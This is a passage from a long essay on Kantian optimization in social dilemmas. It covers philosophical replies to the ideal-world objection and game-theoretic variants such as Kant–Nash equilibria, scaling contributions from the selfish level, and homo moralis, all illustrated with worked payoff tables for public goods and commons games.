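The comments also made Roemer return to whether Kantian optimization is rational. In his 2015 paper he had called it "not irrational", and in his 2017 draft he had conceded that the selfish choice is the rational one in a true one-off game. In his reply he admits that he had been ambiguous about whether it is a rational approach in some situations or a moral one, and says that he does not expect to have had the last word. The answer affects how we should judge a universalizer's losses. If Kantian optimization is meant to serve a person's own interests, it fails her when she cooperates with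 a free-rider and gets −1, but if it is a moral approach, that loss may be a sacrifice she ought to make.

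## Does morality ask you to cooperate with people who do not?

If Kantian optimization is a moral approach, a universalizer who cooperates with a free-rider and gets −1 may have done exactly what she ought to do. Kant would have agreed that the free-rider's conduct does not excuse her. His *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* describes a "realm of ends", a community of rational beings that would exist if everyone followed maxims that could be laws for all. A person who follows such maxims cannot count on everyone else doing the same, he writes, or on nature rewarding her with happiness. Yet the law "still remains in full force, because it commands categorically". Kant calls it a paradox that a mere idea of how people might live together should govern her conduct even when she gains nothing by it.

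Most duties require some sacrifice, so it is no objection to Kant that cooperating can require one. A more serious objection is that following the best rule can be bad for other people too if not everyone follows it.

### Rules that are best only if everyone follows them

The British philosopher Derek Parfit pressed the *ideal world objection* to Kant's test in *On What Matters* (2011). According to *Parfit and Kant on Moral Dilemmas (II)* (2012), a blog post about an earlier draft of the book, he took the test to be whether we could rationally will that everyone act on a given maxim. Pacifism seems to pass, because there would be no wars or murders if everyone gave up violence. But if most people gave it up and a few did not, the few could kill or enslave the rest, and nobody would stop them. The objection is that the test picks the rule that would be best if everyone followed it, then requires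 people to follow that rule even when some do not.

The pacifist's refusal to fight may harm people who never chose pacifism, so she cannot justify it by saying that she is willing to suffer the consequences. Such a sacrifice may also help no one, as when a universalizer hunts stag alone in the stag hunt.

Salomon (2024), in *Maxim and Principle Contractualism*, gives an example in which following a rule does harm because others do not follow it. Suppose global poverty would end if everyone who could afford it gave to poverty relief. But few people give, and the people who run the underfunded charities resent this so much that they do more harm than good with the money they get. A well-off person in this world should not give, but Salomon argues that contractualism, the theory that we must follow the principles nobody could reasonably reject, requires her to. Contractualists judge a principle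 by what would happen if people generally accepted it, and general acceptance of this one would end poverty.

Salomon adapts the case from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski, who traces the problem to a feature of many moral theories. Under these theories, what a person should do depends on a comparison of worlds that differ from the actual one partly in things she does not control. The universalizer's test has this feature too, because she does not control whether the other fishers cut back.

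Salomon proposes judging a person's maxim by what would happen if she alone adopted it as a lasting policy. In his example, a policy of giving would do harm, so nobody has to adopt it. But this replaces "What if everyone did that?" with "What if I did that over time?", and the two questions can have very different answers. Even a lifetime of one visitor's beer cans might make little difference to a long beach. A person who asks only about her own policy may therefore lose the universalizer's reason for carrying her can to the bin.

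### An ideal that becomes a goal

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, starts from the case that has most made Kant's ethics look inhuman. A murderer comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is inside. Kant held that you must not lie to him, whatever the consequences.

Korsgaard argues that Kant's own formula of universal law allows lying to a murderer who hides his intentions. As she reads it, the formula asks whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. Borrowing money on a false promise fails, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe such promises. But the murderer assumes you don't know who he is, so he would believe you even if everyone were known to lie to murderers.

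Kant also stated his principle as a command to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard argues that every lie is wrong under this formula of humanity, because a person cannot agree to something she does not know is happening. So the two formulas lead to different conclusions about the murderer.

Korsgaard's solution borrows a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls worked out his principles of justice on the assumption that everyone complies with them, and thought that dealing with people who do not comply takes further principles. Korsgaard suggests that Kantians do the same for individual conduct. The formula of humanity is the ideal to live up to in ordinary life, but it becomes a goal to work towards when following it would make someone a tool of evil. The formula of universal law always applies, so even in the worst circumstances nobody may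 do what others in the same circumstances could not also do. She points out that Kant took a similar view of war. He thought the highest political good required peace but did not ask nations to be pacifists and fall prey to their enemies.

Korsgaard's version of the test answers the objection about pacifism and gives some guidance about free-riders. Suppose someone withholds a contribution because the others are withholding theirs and she does not want them to live off her. Her action would achieve its purpose even if everyone in her position did the same. Now suppose someone withholds a contribution in order to live off what the others give. If everyone did that, there would be nothing to live off. The test therefore permits the first action and forbids the second, though both people defect.

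It is unclear whether free-riding is bad enough to suspend the ideal. Korsgaard limits the exception to evil circumstances, and her argument concerns people who deceive or coerce others. Someone who promises to help build a flood wall and then stays home has deceived others, at least if he never meant to come. But a fisher who never agreed to any limit and openly fishes as much as he likes has deceived nobody. Rawls's distinction would cover him more easily, since it applies to anyone who does not comply.

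Even where departing from the rule is allowed, it may not be the best response. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find suitable people to give money to. You see through him and could get the money by lying. She concludes that the lie would not be impermissible, but that it would be better to tell him you know what he is up to. Similarly, a universalizer could confront a free-rider before copying him, though players who choose at the same moment and never meet again don't have that option.

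### Writing the condition into the rule

Another reply is to test a better rule. A person could replace "Never use violence" with "Never use violence, except to protect people from those who do". If everyone followed this rule, there would be as much peace as under pacifism, and if some people did not, the others could defend themselves. In the two-player dilemma, the equivalent rule is "Cooperate with people who cooperate", and people who follow it lose nothing to defectors.

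But much worse conditional rules also pass. Consider "Never use violence, unless someone else does, in which case kill as many people as you can". If everyone followed this rule, nobody would use violence, so the instruction to kill would never apply. If we judge rules only by what happens when everyone follows them, we cannot distinguish this rule from the sensible one.

The same thing happens in the ten-person public good. The table compares three rules for a group in which some people follow the rule and the rest are selfish. Each follower gives either 10, as a universalizer would, or 1, as a selfish person would. The table assumes that followers know how many of them there are and give 10 whenever their rule's condition can be met.

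| Rule | All ten follow it | Nine follow it | Four follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 10 whatever the others do | 50 each (total 500) | 41 per follower (total 459.5) | −4 per follower (total 257) |
| Give 10 if at least five others do | 50 each (total 500) | 41 per follower (total 459.5) | 9.5 per follower (total 95) |
| Give 10 only if all the others do | 50 each (total 500) | 9.5 per follower (total 95) | 9.5 per follower (total 95) |

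All three rules give everyone 50 if everyone complies. But under the strictest rule, a single free-rider makes the other nine stop giving, and each of them gets 9.5 instead of 41. This also punishes the free-rider, who gets 9.5 instead of 90.5, but the group earns almost four fifths less than if the nine had kept giving.

Another problem with conditional rules is that everyone can follow one without anyone cooperating. If two people live by "Cooperate with people who cooperate" and both defect, each is following the rule correctly, because the other is not cooperating. This helps to explain why Salomon does not think contractualists can escape by adopting the principle "Give to poverty relief, unless it is not customary, in which case do not". The poor could reasonably object that poverty would end if people accepted the simple principle, whereas under the conditional one nobody has to give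 first. Salomon notes that Parfit also rejected conditional principles as a solution, though on different grounds.

Under a good conditional rule, people who are willing to cooperate would therefore have to find one another rather than just wait for others to start. The rule would also need a sensible instruction for when some people refuse.

### Doing one's part with whoever is willing

Utilitarians, who hold that people should bring about the best consequences, reached a similar problem from a different starting point. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, finds two convictions behind their disagreements. The first is that each person should produce the best consequences she can in her circumstances, and the second is that any group of people should produce the best consequences they can together. Act-utilitarians start from the first, and utilitarians who ask what would happen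 if everyone did the same start from the second.

In a stag hunt, doing what is best given others' choices can conflict with doing what would be best if everyone did it. Two act-utilitarians who both hunt hare get 3 each, a total of 6. If either switched to stag alone, the total would fall to 3, so each is doing the best she can given the other's choice, even though hunting stag together would give them a total of 8. A utilitarian who always does what would be best if everyone did it avoids this mistake, but she hunts stag even when her partner hunts hare.

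Regan wanted a theory that avoids both mistakes. He called such a theory "adaptable", according to *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about the book. The people who follow an adaptable theory, however many there are, always produce the best consequences they can as a group, given what everyone else does. The post reports that Regan proved that no traditional theory is adaptable. By a traditional theory he meant any theory that tells people to choose between actions that can be described without mentioning their motives, such as pushing a button or not pushing it.

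Under Regan's alternative, co-operative utilitarianism, a person first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. She then does her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. In the stag hunt, she hunts stag if her partner is willing to cooperate and hare if not. Regan credits an earlier version of the idea to the economist Roy Harrod, who suggested that when only some people follow a useful practice, such as keeping promises, a person should ask whether the practice would still be worthwhile if only the conscientious people followed it.

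The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed Harrod's suggestion as either circular or self-contradictory. The worry is understandable. If you and I are each willing to cooperate only with people who are willing to cooperate, neither of us can tell whether the other qualifies without first settling whether we qualify ourselves. Regan spends two difficult chapters arguing that the idea is coherent when properly understood. He concedes that his theory has a defect but claims that no theory could do better.

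Co-operative utilitarianism prevents waste, but it does not protect cooperators from free-riders, because a utilitarian counts the free-riders' gains too. In the two-player dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 and gives the defector 2, so she should cooperate if only payoffs matter.

She fares even worse on the four-user commons. If the aim is to maximize the four users' total earnings, a lone cooperator among three selfish users should take nothing. The others then each take 5 and earn 25, for a total of 75, compared with 64 in an all-selfish group. If three of the four cooperate, they should still take nothing. The free-rider takes 10 and earns 100, the most the resource can yield, and the cooperators earn nothing. Regan does not commit himself to adding up earnings this way, since he deliberately leaves open which consequences are good. Someone who thought it bad in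 itself for one person to get everything could follow his two steps and reach a different plan.

### Rules for a world with some non-compliance

Rule consequentialists judge actions by the rules that would have the best consequences, so they are an obvious target for the ideal world objection. Parfit came to think that Kantians should be rule consequentialists too. In *Responses* (2017), he claims that Kant's formula of universal law succeeds once revised in two ways, but only because it then supports rule consequentialism.

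The philosopher Brad Hooker tried to answer the objection in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) by assuming less than full compliance. He asks which code of rules would have the best expected consequences if about 90% of each new generation accepted it. Such a code needs rules for dealing with the other 10%, so it would not be pacifist. In a group of ten, 90% acceptance leaves one free-rider. The middle column of the table shows that this rules out the strictest of the three rules, under which the other nine stop giving because of that one person.

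However, it does not settle the choice between the other two, which have the same results when nine people comply. They differ only when five or fewer do, which is when a universalizer most needs to know whether she may stop. *Climb every mountain?*, a paper criticizing Parfit, argues for "variable-rate rule-utilitarianism", in which a rule-consequentialist considers every possible level of acceptance. If the group's total is what counts, this approach breaks the tie in the flood-wall game in favour of giving 10 whatever the others do, even though four followers would each be better off if they all stopped. So considering lower levels of compliance gets rid of the absurd rules, but it does not by itself excuse anyone from cooperating with free-riders.

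Hooker also includes a rule that people should prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. Salomon argues that contractualists cannot solve the problem of the resentful charities in this way. If people all accepted the rule "Avoid disaster, unless you are causing it by giving to poverty relief", they would all give, the charities would stop being resentful, and poverty would end. Judged by what would happen if people generally accepted it, the rule with the dangerous exception is better than the rule without it. Podgorski reaches a similar conclusion about rule-consequentialism. Korsgaard worries more generally that nobody can say how bad consequences must be to justify breaking a rule. If very bad consequences justify it, it is hard to explain why slightly bad ones do not.

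### Doing more, doing the same or stopping

When some people do not do their share, the others might have to do more. Suppose ten well-off people could prevent a famine by giving $100 each, and five of them refuse. If the other five can afford it, a consequentialist who just wants the best outcome would ask them for $200 each.

Liam Murphy rejected this in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He regards helping others as a shared project and thinks it is unfair for that project to demand more of some people because others do not comply. On his view, the five may give $200 each, but they have to give only $100, the amount they would owe if everyone complied. The obvious objection is that the people facing famine then get only half of the help they need, through no fault of their own. Murphy answers that the people who refused are responsible for the shortfall.

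The same cap, applied to the commons, requires a universalizer to limit herself to 2.5, the amount she would take if everyone restrained themselves, but not to give up her whole share to make up for free-riders. She still suffers an absolute loss if she is the only one who restrains herself.

To justify no longer paying for a flood wall that shelters her selfish neighbours, a universalizer needs a different argument, such as the one based on Korsgaard's reading of the universal law formula. That argument permits her to stop but does not require it. She does nothing wrong if she keeps paying, and she may have good reasons to.

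It is harder to show that she *ought* to stop cooperating. Korsgaard thinks we have a similar duty to lie to the murderer at the door, partly because he is trying to use our honesty as "a resource for evil" and self-respect requires us not to let him. She describes this as a duty of virtue, not of justice, so a person who tells the truth anyway shows a moral failing but does not take part in the murder, and nobody may punish them for it. Kant similarly wrote that we should not let others trample on our rights with impunity. But a free-rider who never agreed to contribute has not obviously violated anyone's rights, and what he takes advantage of usually serves a good purpose. If self-respect forbade her to help him at all, it would also forbid her to contribute to most public goods, because free-riders benefit from those too.

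Whether it is fair to stop cooperating also depends on who else it affects. In the two-player dilemma, a universalizer who defects against a defector reduces the defector's payoff from 2 to 0 and harms nobody else. In the ten-person public good, suppose that nine people universalize and one of them stops giving in protest against the free-rider. She gains 40.5, but the free-rider and the eight people still giving each lose 9. Because she cannot withdraw her contribution from the free-rider alone, she has to justify her protest to the other eight as well.

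## Can the universalizing test leave free-riders out?

A universalizer loses to free-riders because she imagines them changing their actions along with her. She could still ask "What if everyone did this?" but include only other universalizers in "everyone." Or she could include the whole group but measure each person's action from a different starting point, so that a free-rider's imagined action doesn't change.

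### Counting only the people who would move with you

In *Kant-Nash Equilibria in a Quantity-Setting Oligopoly*, Long (2016) studied markets where some firms universalize and the rest maximize their own profit. He distinguished an "inclusive" equilibrium, in which a universalizing firm imagines every firm following its example, from an "exclusive" one, in which it imagines only the other universalizing firms doing so.

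Grafton, Kompas and Long generalized the idea in *A brave new world?*. They define a player's *co-movers* as herself and the agents she supposes would scale their activity up or down with her. When she considers a change, she imagines all her co-movers multiplying their activity levels by the same factor r while everyone else's levels stay the same. A generalized Kant–Nash equilibrium is a set of activity levels at which every player's payoff is largest when r = 1.

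The definition covers two familiar equilibria. If each player's only co-mover is herself, it gives the Nash equilibrium, and if everyone counts everyone, it gives Roemer's Kantian equilibrium. The new case lies between them. A group of universalizers count one another and nobody else, while each person outside the group counts only herself. Grafton, Kompas and Long call the result a *Kant–Nash equilibrium*. (They also allow a player to suppose that others would follow her only part of the way.)

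They show that under weak assumptions a Kant–Nash equilibrium is Pareto efficient for the universalizers as a group. The universalizers act like a single player in an ordinary Nash game against each free-rider.

In the ten-person public good, suppose that k people universalize and know how many they are. Each imagines all k of them giving x. Her payoff would then be kx − x²/2 plus what the free-riders give. This is largest at x = k, so she gives k.

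| Universalizers among the ten | Each universalizer gives | Each universalizer gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 22 | 39.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – |

A lone universalizer has no others to act with, so she gives 1 like the rest. In general, each of k universalizers gets (k − 1)²/2 more than she would in an all-selfish group, so she never suffers an absolute loss. Under the simplest test, by contrast, four universalizers each give 10 and end up with −4. Leaving the free-riders out of the test also lowers this group's total from 257 to 185, because each free-rider gets 21.5 instead of 45.5.

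### Why a fourth person would rather stay out

The table also shows how becoming a universalizer changes a person's payoff. If three people already universalize, she gets 15.5 by staying selfish and 14 by joining them. If she joins, each of the other three gives one more unit and she gives three more, so the total rises by 6, but her own cost rises from 0.5 to 8. The third person to join does equally well either way, and only the second is strictly better off joining.

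Economists who modeled climate treaties between selfish countries in the 1990s reached the same small numbers. They call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *A brave new world?* recounts that models with identical countries and a similar cost structure predicted that only two or three countries would sign. Other models allowed larger coalitions, but only when these did the world little good. Grafton, Kompas and Long think actual climate policy has been a little less dismal than this, and suggest that some citizens feel a responsibility that the treaty models leave out.

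Their equilibrium does not remove the incentive to stay out. It takes as given who universalizes and describes only what those people do. A universalizer could ask whether she would like everyone to become a universalizer, and she would say yes, since all ten would then get 50 instead of 9.5. But she would then be counting the free-riders again. Once she knows whom to count, she can use the co-mover test to decide how much to give, but the test gives a selfish person no reason to become a universalizer.

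The test also depends on how she knows whom to count. Kant–Nash equilibrium assumes common knowledge and a group whose members all count one another. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (Kordonis, 2016) drops the second assumption. Each player imagines belonging to a group that would all follow the same strategy, and the group may be based on class, religion or nationality. Because the group is imagined, a player may count someone who does not count her.

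Mistakes of this kind do little harm in the flood-wall game. Suppose four people universalize, but each mistakes a free-rider for a universalizer and so believes there are five. They give 5 each and get 13.5 instead of 14. They avoid an absolute loss as long as they believe there are no more than seven universalizers, and in general k universalizers are safe up to a belief of 2k − 1. Counting too few people also does fairly little harm. In a fishing example from Kordonis, if every fisher imagines only half of the others moving with her, the group still captures about 82% of the gain it would get from full universalizing.

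### Merging can be a mistake

Co-movers do worse on the commons. The universalizers together choose the total harvest that is best for them, given what the free-riders take, and then split it.

| Universalizers among the four | Each universalizer takes | Each universalizer earns | Each free-rider takes | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 25 |
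| 3 | 2.2 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 44.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 25 | – | – |

Two universalizers earn 12.5 each and three earn 14.8 each, less than the 16 that everyone earns in an all-selfish group. Two universalizers earn less because they act as one player, so with the two free-riders the resource in effect has three users instead of four. Each of the three takes 5 and earns 25, and the two universalizers split their 25. The arithmetic is the same in a market where four firms sell the same product. If two of them merge, they earn less together than they did apart.

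Three universalizers earn less under the co-mover test than under the simplest test, where they earn 15.6. Universalizers using the simplest test take 2.5 whatever the free-rider does, while co-movers cut back further when he expands. The difference grows with group size. If a hundred people use the resource, it takes 68 universalizers using the simplest test, or 92 co-movers, for them to earn more than they would in an all-selfish group.

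These figures conflict with the claim in *A brave new world?* that a larger share of universalizers means a cleaner environment and higher payoffs for both types. On the four-user commons, the environment improves with each universalizer, but when a second joins the first, each of the two gets 12.5 instead of 16. In the climate model, a country's payoff rises with its own emissions and otherwise depends only on the world total. The same is true on the commons, so the claim needs some further assumption about payoffs.

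Whether universalizers gain by cutting back depends on how strongly free-riders react. If two universalizers shared the resource with two free-riders who always took 4 each, the universalizers would take 3 each and earn 18 each, more than in the all-selfish group. Their loss comes entirely from the free-riders' expansion to 5. So if each tonne of emissions does the same harm however much others emit, selfish countries have no reason to change when the universalizers cut back, and the climate works like the flood wall. If a tonne does more harm when total emissions are higher, selfish countries will emit more as others emit less, and if they react strongly enough, the first few universalizers will be worse off than if they had acted selfishly too.

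Long (2020), in *A Dynamic Game with Interaction Between Kantian Players and Nashian Players*, applied the idea to a resource that people exploit repeatedly, with no end date. He found that enough universalizers can substantially mitigate the tragedy of the commons without anyone punishing the others. But the universalizers can still end up worse off. With three universalizers on the four-user commons, total earnings rise from 64 to about 89, and the free-rider gains more than the whole increase.

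### Starting from what a selfish person would do

Sloev and Lianos proved that a universalizer using the multiplicative test loses to a free-rider in a two-person public good. They also proposed a remedy, which relies on the fact that zero times anything is zero.

In the two-person flood-wall game, a selfish optimizer gives 1 whatever the other does. If the universalizer imagines scaling both contributions from zero, she pictures the free-rider giving more than 1 when she gives more, and ends up with a payoff of 1.31 to his 2.12. If she instead scales only the part of each contribution above 1, she pictures him staying at 1 whatever the factor, because he gives nothing above 1. She then chooses how much she would like to give above 1 when he gives 1, which is nothing. Both give 1 and get a payoff of 1.5.

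Two universalizers who meet can still reach the efficient outcome, in which each gives 2 and gets 2, because when each gives 1 above the selfish level, neither would want both extra amounts scaled up or down. A universalizer therefore does better than a selfish optimizer when she meets another universalizer, and no worse when she meets a free-rider. This strongly affects whether universalizers survive under selection.

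Two universalizers who both give exactly 1 also pass the test, since scaling two zeros changes nothing. Sloev and Lianos again assume that the universalizers reach the better outcome, but here the worse one is the ordinary selfish outcome, which the theory was meant to get them out of.

### A conditional rule in disguise?

Sloev and Lianos stress that their universalizer applies the same criterion to everybody, whereas the Kantians of Curry and Roemer switch to selfish reasoning when they meet a free-rider. But how much she gives still depends on how much the other person gives. If the other person gives y, with y at least 1, the contribution that passes her test is 1 + √(y − 1), so she gives 1 to someone who gives 1 and 2 to someone who gives 2.

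Scaling from zero also makes her contribution depend on his. If he gives y, the amount that passes the test is ½(1 + √(1 + 4y)), which is 1.62 when he gives 1 and 2 when he gives 2. The starting points differ mainly in how much she gives to someone who gives the selfish amount. Only the simplest universalizer gives the same amount, 2, to everyone.

This conditional rule is oddly generous in response to small gifts. If a selfish person gives 1.01 and the universalizer sees it before she chooses, she gives 1.1. Someone who knew her rule and moved first would do best by giving about 1.63, and she would answer with 1.79. He would then get about 2.1 and she would get about 1.8. He can still profit from her, but she also does better than in the selfish outcome whenever he gives more than 1.

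Absurd conditions pass the universalizing test as easily as sensible ones. This universalizer avoids that problem because the test generates her condition instead of leaving her to choose one. But somebody still has to choose the selfish level as the start of the scale, because the test does not determine it.

The universalizer also needs more information than the simplest test requires. To scale from the selfish level, she must know what a selfish person would give and either see the other's contribution or know his type. Sloev and Lianos assume that types are observable.

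Suppose instead that she meets strangers and knows only that half of them are selfish, so she has to give everyone the same amount. She imagines that the universalizing half would scale their contributions above the selfish level along with hers, and she gives 1.5. Her average payoff is 1.625 and the free-riders' is 1.75, so they again do better than she does, although both types do better than the 1.5 they would get in an all-selfish population.

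### The larger games

Sloev and Lianos's result is for two players and is clearest in games where the selfish action is best whatever the other player does. The same rule can be worked out by hand for the other games in this comparison. Each cell lists the universalizer's payoff first and the free-rider's second.

| | Simplest test | Counting co-movers | Scaling from the selfish level |
|---|---|---|---|
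| Public good, four of ten universalize | −4 / 45.5 | 14 / 21.5 | 14 / 21.5 |
| Commons, two of four universalize | 12.5 / 25 | 12.5 / 25 | 16 / 16 |
| Commons, three of four universalize | 15.6 / 39.1 | 14.8 / 44.4 | 16.7 / 25 |

In the public good case, scaling contributions from the selfish level gives exactly the co-mover result. Free-riders give nothing above the selfish level of 1, so the change universalizers imagine leaves them out without anyone having to list who is a universalizer.

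The commons is more complicated because a free-rider who sees others take less than the selfish level of 4 takes more than 4. When a universalizer imagines scaling everyone's departure from that level, his excess grows along with her restraint, which makes restraint look less attractive. With two universalizers, no restraint passes the test, and everyone takes 4. With three, each takes 3.3 and the free-rider takes 5. He earns 25, exactly what he would earn as the fourth universalizer, so he no longer gains by staying out.

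A universalizer who scales from the selfish level cannot suffer an absolute loss in an outcome that passes her test, provided she knows what everyone is actually doing and the free-riders' overshoot scales like everything else, as the table assumes. Scaling everyone's departure from the selfish level by zero gives the all-selfish outcome, and if she preferred that, the actual outcome would fail her test.

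Sloev and Lianos extend their test to such departures in another way, without this guarantee. When the universalizer imagines raising her extra contribution by 10%, she imagines a free-rider who gives less than the selfish amount cutting his shortfall by 10%. In one of their examples, each extra unit of a public good is worth less the more of it there is, so a free-rider gives less when the other person gives more. The selfish outcome, in which each gets about 1.63, passes the test, but so does one in which the universalizer gets about 1.5 and the free-rider about 1.8. Sloev and Lianos exclude the second outcome by assuming that the players settle on the symmetric one.

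Their second attempt, *Moral Geometry* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026), deals with such games directly. It first shows that scaling from zero works badly for two firms selling the same product, whose payoffs have the same form as the commons. Suppose one universalizer and one free-rider use the resource from the commons example. She is content only if the total taken is 10. He always takes half of what she leaves, so the total can be 10 only if she takes nothing. He then takes 10 and earns 100, while she earns 0. Two selfish users would earn 44.4 each.

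In their remedy, the universalizer publicly and irrevocably picks a scale for actions before the game. The scale must put larger actions higher and be the same for both players, but it can be stretched in some places and squeezed in others. In effect, she chooses how much weight to give the free-rider's imagined move relative to her own. If she gives it half the weight, she takes 4 and earns 32. If she gives it a tenth, she takes 6.2 and earns 42.8. Sloev and Lianos prove that in games like this one she can get as close as she likes to the selfish payoff, 44.4 here, but never reach it.

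A universalizer who gives the free-rider no weight is a selfish optimizer, so she earns only the selfish payoff. To beat it, she would have to use different scales for the two of them and imagine him taking less whenever she took more, which is no longer universalizing. A universalizing firm can do better in price competition, where a rival raises its price when the firm does. It can earn as much as a firm that sets its price first, though the gain is tiny in the paper's example, about 44.6 against 44.4.

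### Who decides what counts as doing the same?

If a universalizer can protect herself by choosing a scale, then the test's moral conclusions depend a good deal on that choice. Itai Sher raised the underlying problem in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020), part of a symposium on Roemer's book. The outcome of the multiplicative test depends on how people measure their actions, even when the actions and their consequences are the same.

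The two fishers who share a lake are an example. She fishes 11 hours and he fishes 5.5, and these hours pass the test because neither would like everyone's hours scaled up or down. If each has 16 waking hours, she rests for 5 and he rests for 10.5. If both rested 10% longer, she would fish half an hour less and he would fish about an hour less. Her payoff would rise from 242 to 250, and his would fall from 121 to 109. She would therefore want everyone to rest more, so the same day fails the test when it is described in hours of rest.

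The objection doesn't apply to a selfish optimizer, because choosing his best number of fishing hours is the same as choosing his best number of resting hours. It also doesn't apply to identical people who ask which single action would be best for everybody to take. It does apply when people differ, including when some are free-riders. In the two-person flood-wall game, a universalizer facing a free-rider gives 2 if she imagines both adding the same amount, 1.62 if she imagines scaling from zero, and 1 if she imagines scaling from the selfish level.

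The dependence itself is not in dispute, and Sloev and Lianos credit the point to both Sher's comment and Roemer's reply. Roemer's theory offers one way to choose a scale, which is to match it to how the group shares its proceeds. When all the fishers universalize, this is a reason to use fishing hours rather than hours of rest as the scale. It gives no guidance in a mixed group, which will not reach full efficiency on any scale.

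Kordonis makes a related objection, showing that Roemer's equilibrium for the lake amounts to each fisher asking by what factor everyone should multiply what they did last time, so the answer depends on the status quo. Kant strongly opposed deriving moral rules from experience. Kordonis concludes that experience probably affects people too much in Roemer's model and too little in his own.

*The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) proves that any efficient outcome in which everyone's action is above zero, however unequal, passes the multiplicative test for some choice of each player's starting point. Which of these outcomes passes therefore depends almost entirely on the starting points. Sloev and Lianos see this as an advantage, because universalizing ensures efficiency and a society can choose its starting points according to its own view of fairness, perhaps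 as minimum standards, which people may find easier to agree on than final shares.

But a test that can approve any efficient outcome does not help people choose among those outcomes. If two people disagree about who should give more, each can find starting points that support her view, and both can truthfully say they are acting as they would want everyone to act. They would then have to agree on the starting points, and the test does not help them do that.

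### Universalizing when people are unequal

Kordonis quotes a Woody Allen parody in which Kant proposes that we order lunch as if we were ordering for every human being on earth. This is a problem if the man at the next table does not eat guacamole. The two people with incomes of 1 and 3 who share a public good have a similar problem. If each picks the contribution she would like both to make, the poorer one picks 0.5 and the richer one 1.5, so they do not agree on the rule.

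Grillo's remedy counts contributions as alike when they bring equal gains over the selfish outcome. Each person asks which contribution she would choose if the other made the matching one. The poorer person ends up contributing about 0.19 and the richer one 1.81. Their payoffs are 1.625 and 2.375, so each gains 0.125 over the selfish outcome. Under Roemer's test, the poorer person's payoff is 1.

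Grillo generalizes this to gains in fixed proportions. The players agree on a target, which can be any efficient outcome that is better for everyone than the selfish one, and each asks how far she would want to go towards it if everyone went equally far. They would all want to go the whole way. Universalizing therefore gets people to a target but does not pick it, as with the choice of starting points.

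Unlike equal gains, a target does not require comparing one person's gains with another's, but the size of each person's gains must still be meaningful. Grillo notes a similar difficulty in bargaining theory, where a result shows that no solution for two people can be based only on how they rank the outcomes.

His proposal does not protect anyone from free-riders, because each person chooses her contribution without looking at what the other does. If the richer person turns selfish, she cuts her contribution to about 1.41 and gets 2.54. The poorer one still gives 0.19 and gets 1.29, less than if both had been selfish. Grillo requires universalizers to be right about one another, and that condition fails as soon as one person is not a universalizer.

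Scaling from the selfish level also handles this case. In the selfish outcome, the poorer person gives 0 and the richer one gives 1.5. If both scale what they give above those amounts, they give 0.2 and 1.8 and get 1.6 and 2.4, so both gain, although not equally. If either is selfish, both fall back to the selfish outcome and neither has lost anything. The two fishers also gain when they scale their cutbacks from the selfish 12 and 8 hours, which leaves them fishing about 10 and 6.4 hours. She gets 225 fish instead of 216, and he gets 136 instead of 128. The weaker fisher, who lost 7 fish when they scaled their hours from zero, now gains 8.

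Both approaches use the selfish outcome as the benchmark, and Grillo notes that an equal division of the gains will appeal to people only to the extent that they think the benchmark is fair. In the lake example, the stronger fisher is 88 fish ahead when both fishers are selfish and 89 ahead after both universalize from that outcome.

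## What changes if universalization gets only part of the weight?

A universalizer who leaves free-riders out of her test, or who measures everyone from the selfish level, still decides entirely by the test. She could instead keep everyone in it but let it count for only part of her decision. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced such an agent in 2013 and called it *homo moralis*. With two players, her utility from taking action x when the other player takes action y is

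(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The first payoff, π(x, y), is what she gets. The second, π(x, x), is what she would get if the other player did the same. The weight κ (kappa), which lies between 0 and 1, is her *degree of morality*. At 0 she is a selfish optimizer, and at 1 she is the simplest kind of universalizer.

Alger and Weibull derived this agent from an evolutionary model, not as a defence against free-riders. In that model, the κ that survives depends on how often agents meet their own type. Partial weight is still an obvious remedy to try, because an agent who cares about her actual payoff has some reason to avoid being exploited. In *Evolution and Kantian morality*, Alger and Weibull (2016) stress that she has correct expectations about what others will do and uses the comparison only to judge her own action.

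### One threshold for every partner

Suppose homo moralis plays the two-player dilemma with a cooperator. If she cooperates, both payoffs in the formula are 1, so her utility is 1. If she defects, she gets 2 but would get 0 if both defected, so her utility is 2(1 − κ). If the other player defects, cooperating gives her −(1 − κ) + κ, or 2κ − 1, and defecting gives her 0. In both cases she cooperates exactly when κ is above ½.

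At κ = 0.4, she defects on everyone, including people who cooperate with her. At κ = 0.6, she cooperates with everyone and gets −1 from each defector, as a full universalizer does. The weight κ determines whether free-riders can exploit her, but it does not let her treat them differently from cooperators.

In the prisoner's dilemma, homo moralis can cooperate even when κ is below 1. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 1 more than mutual defection, and defecting on a particular partner pays g more than cooperating with him. By the formula, homo moralis then cooperates with him when κ is above g/(1 + g). This threshold is ½ when g is 1 and 0.95 when g is 19, and it is always below 1. Istrate claims that homo moralis acts like a selfish optimizer in the prisoner's dilemma unless κ is exactly 1, and credits this to Alger and Weibull's 2013 paper, but the formula does not support the claim.

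Istrate makes the same claim about constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and there it is correct. If two players in identical positions act alike in such a game, each gets half of a fixed total whatever they do. The universalizing part of the formula is then the same for every action, so only the selfish part affects the choice.

He proposes a different agent, who gives up the universalizing action only for a payoff more than λ times what that action would bring if everyone took it. In the two-player dilemma, this agent defects against a cooperator if λ is below 2. Read literally, the definition makes her cooperate with a defector whatever λ is, because defecting would give her a payoff of 0, so she is no harder to exploit.

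### When the partner's choice matters

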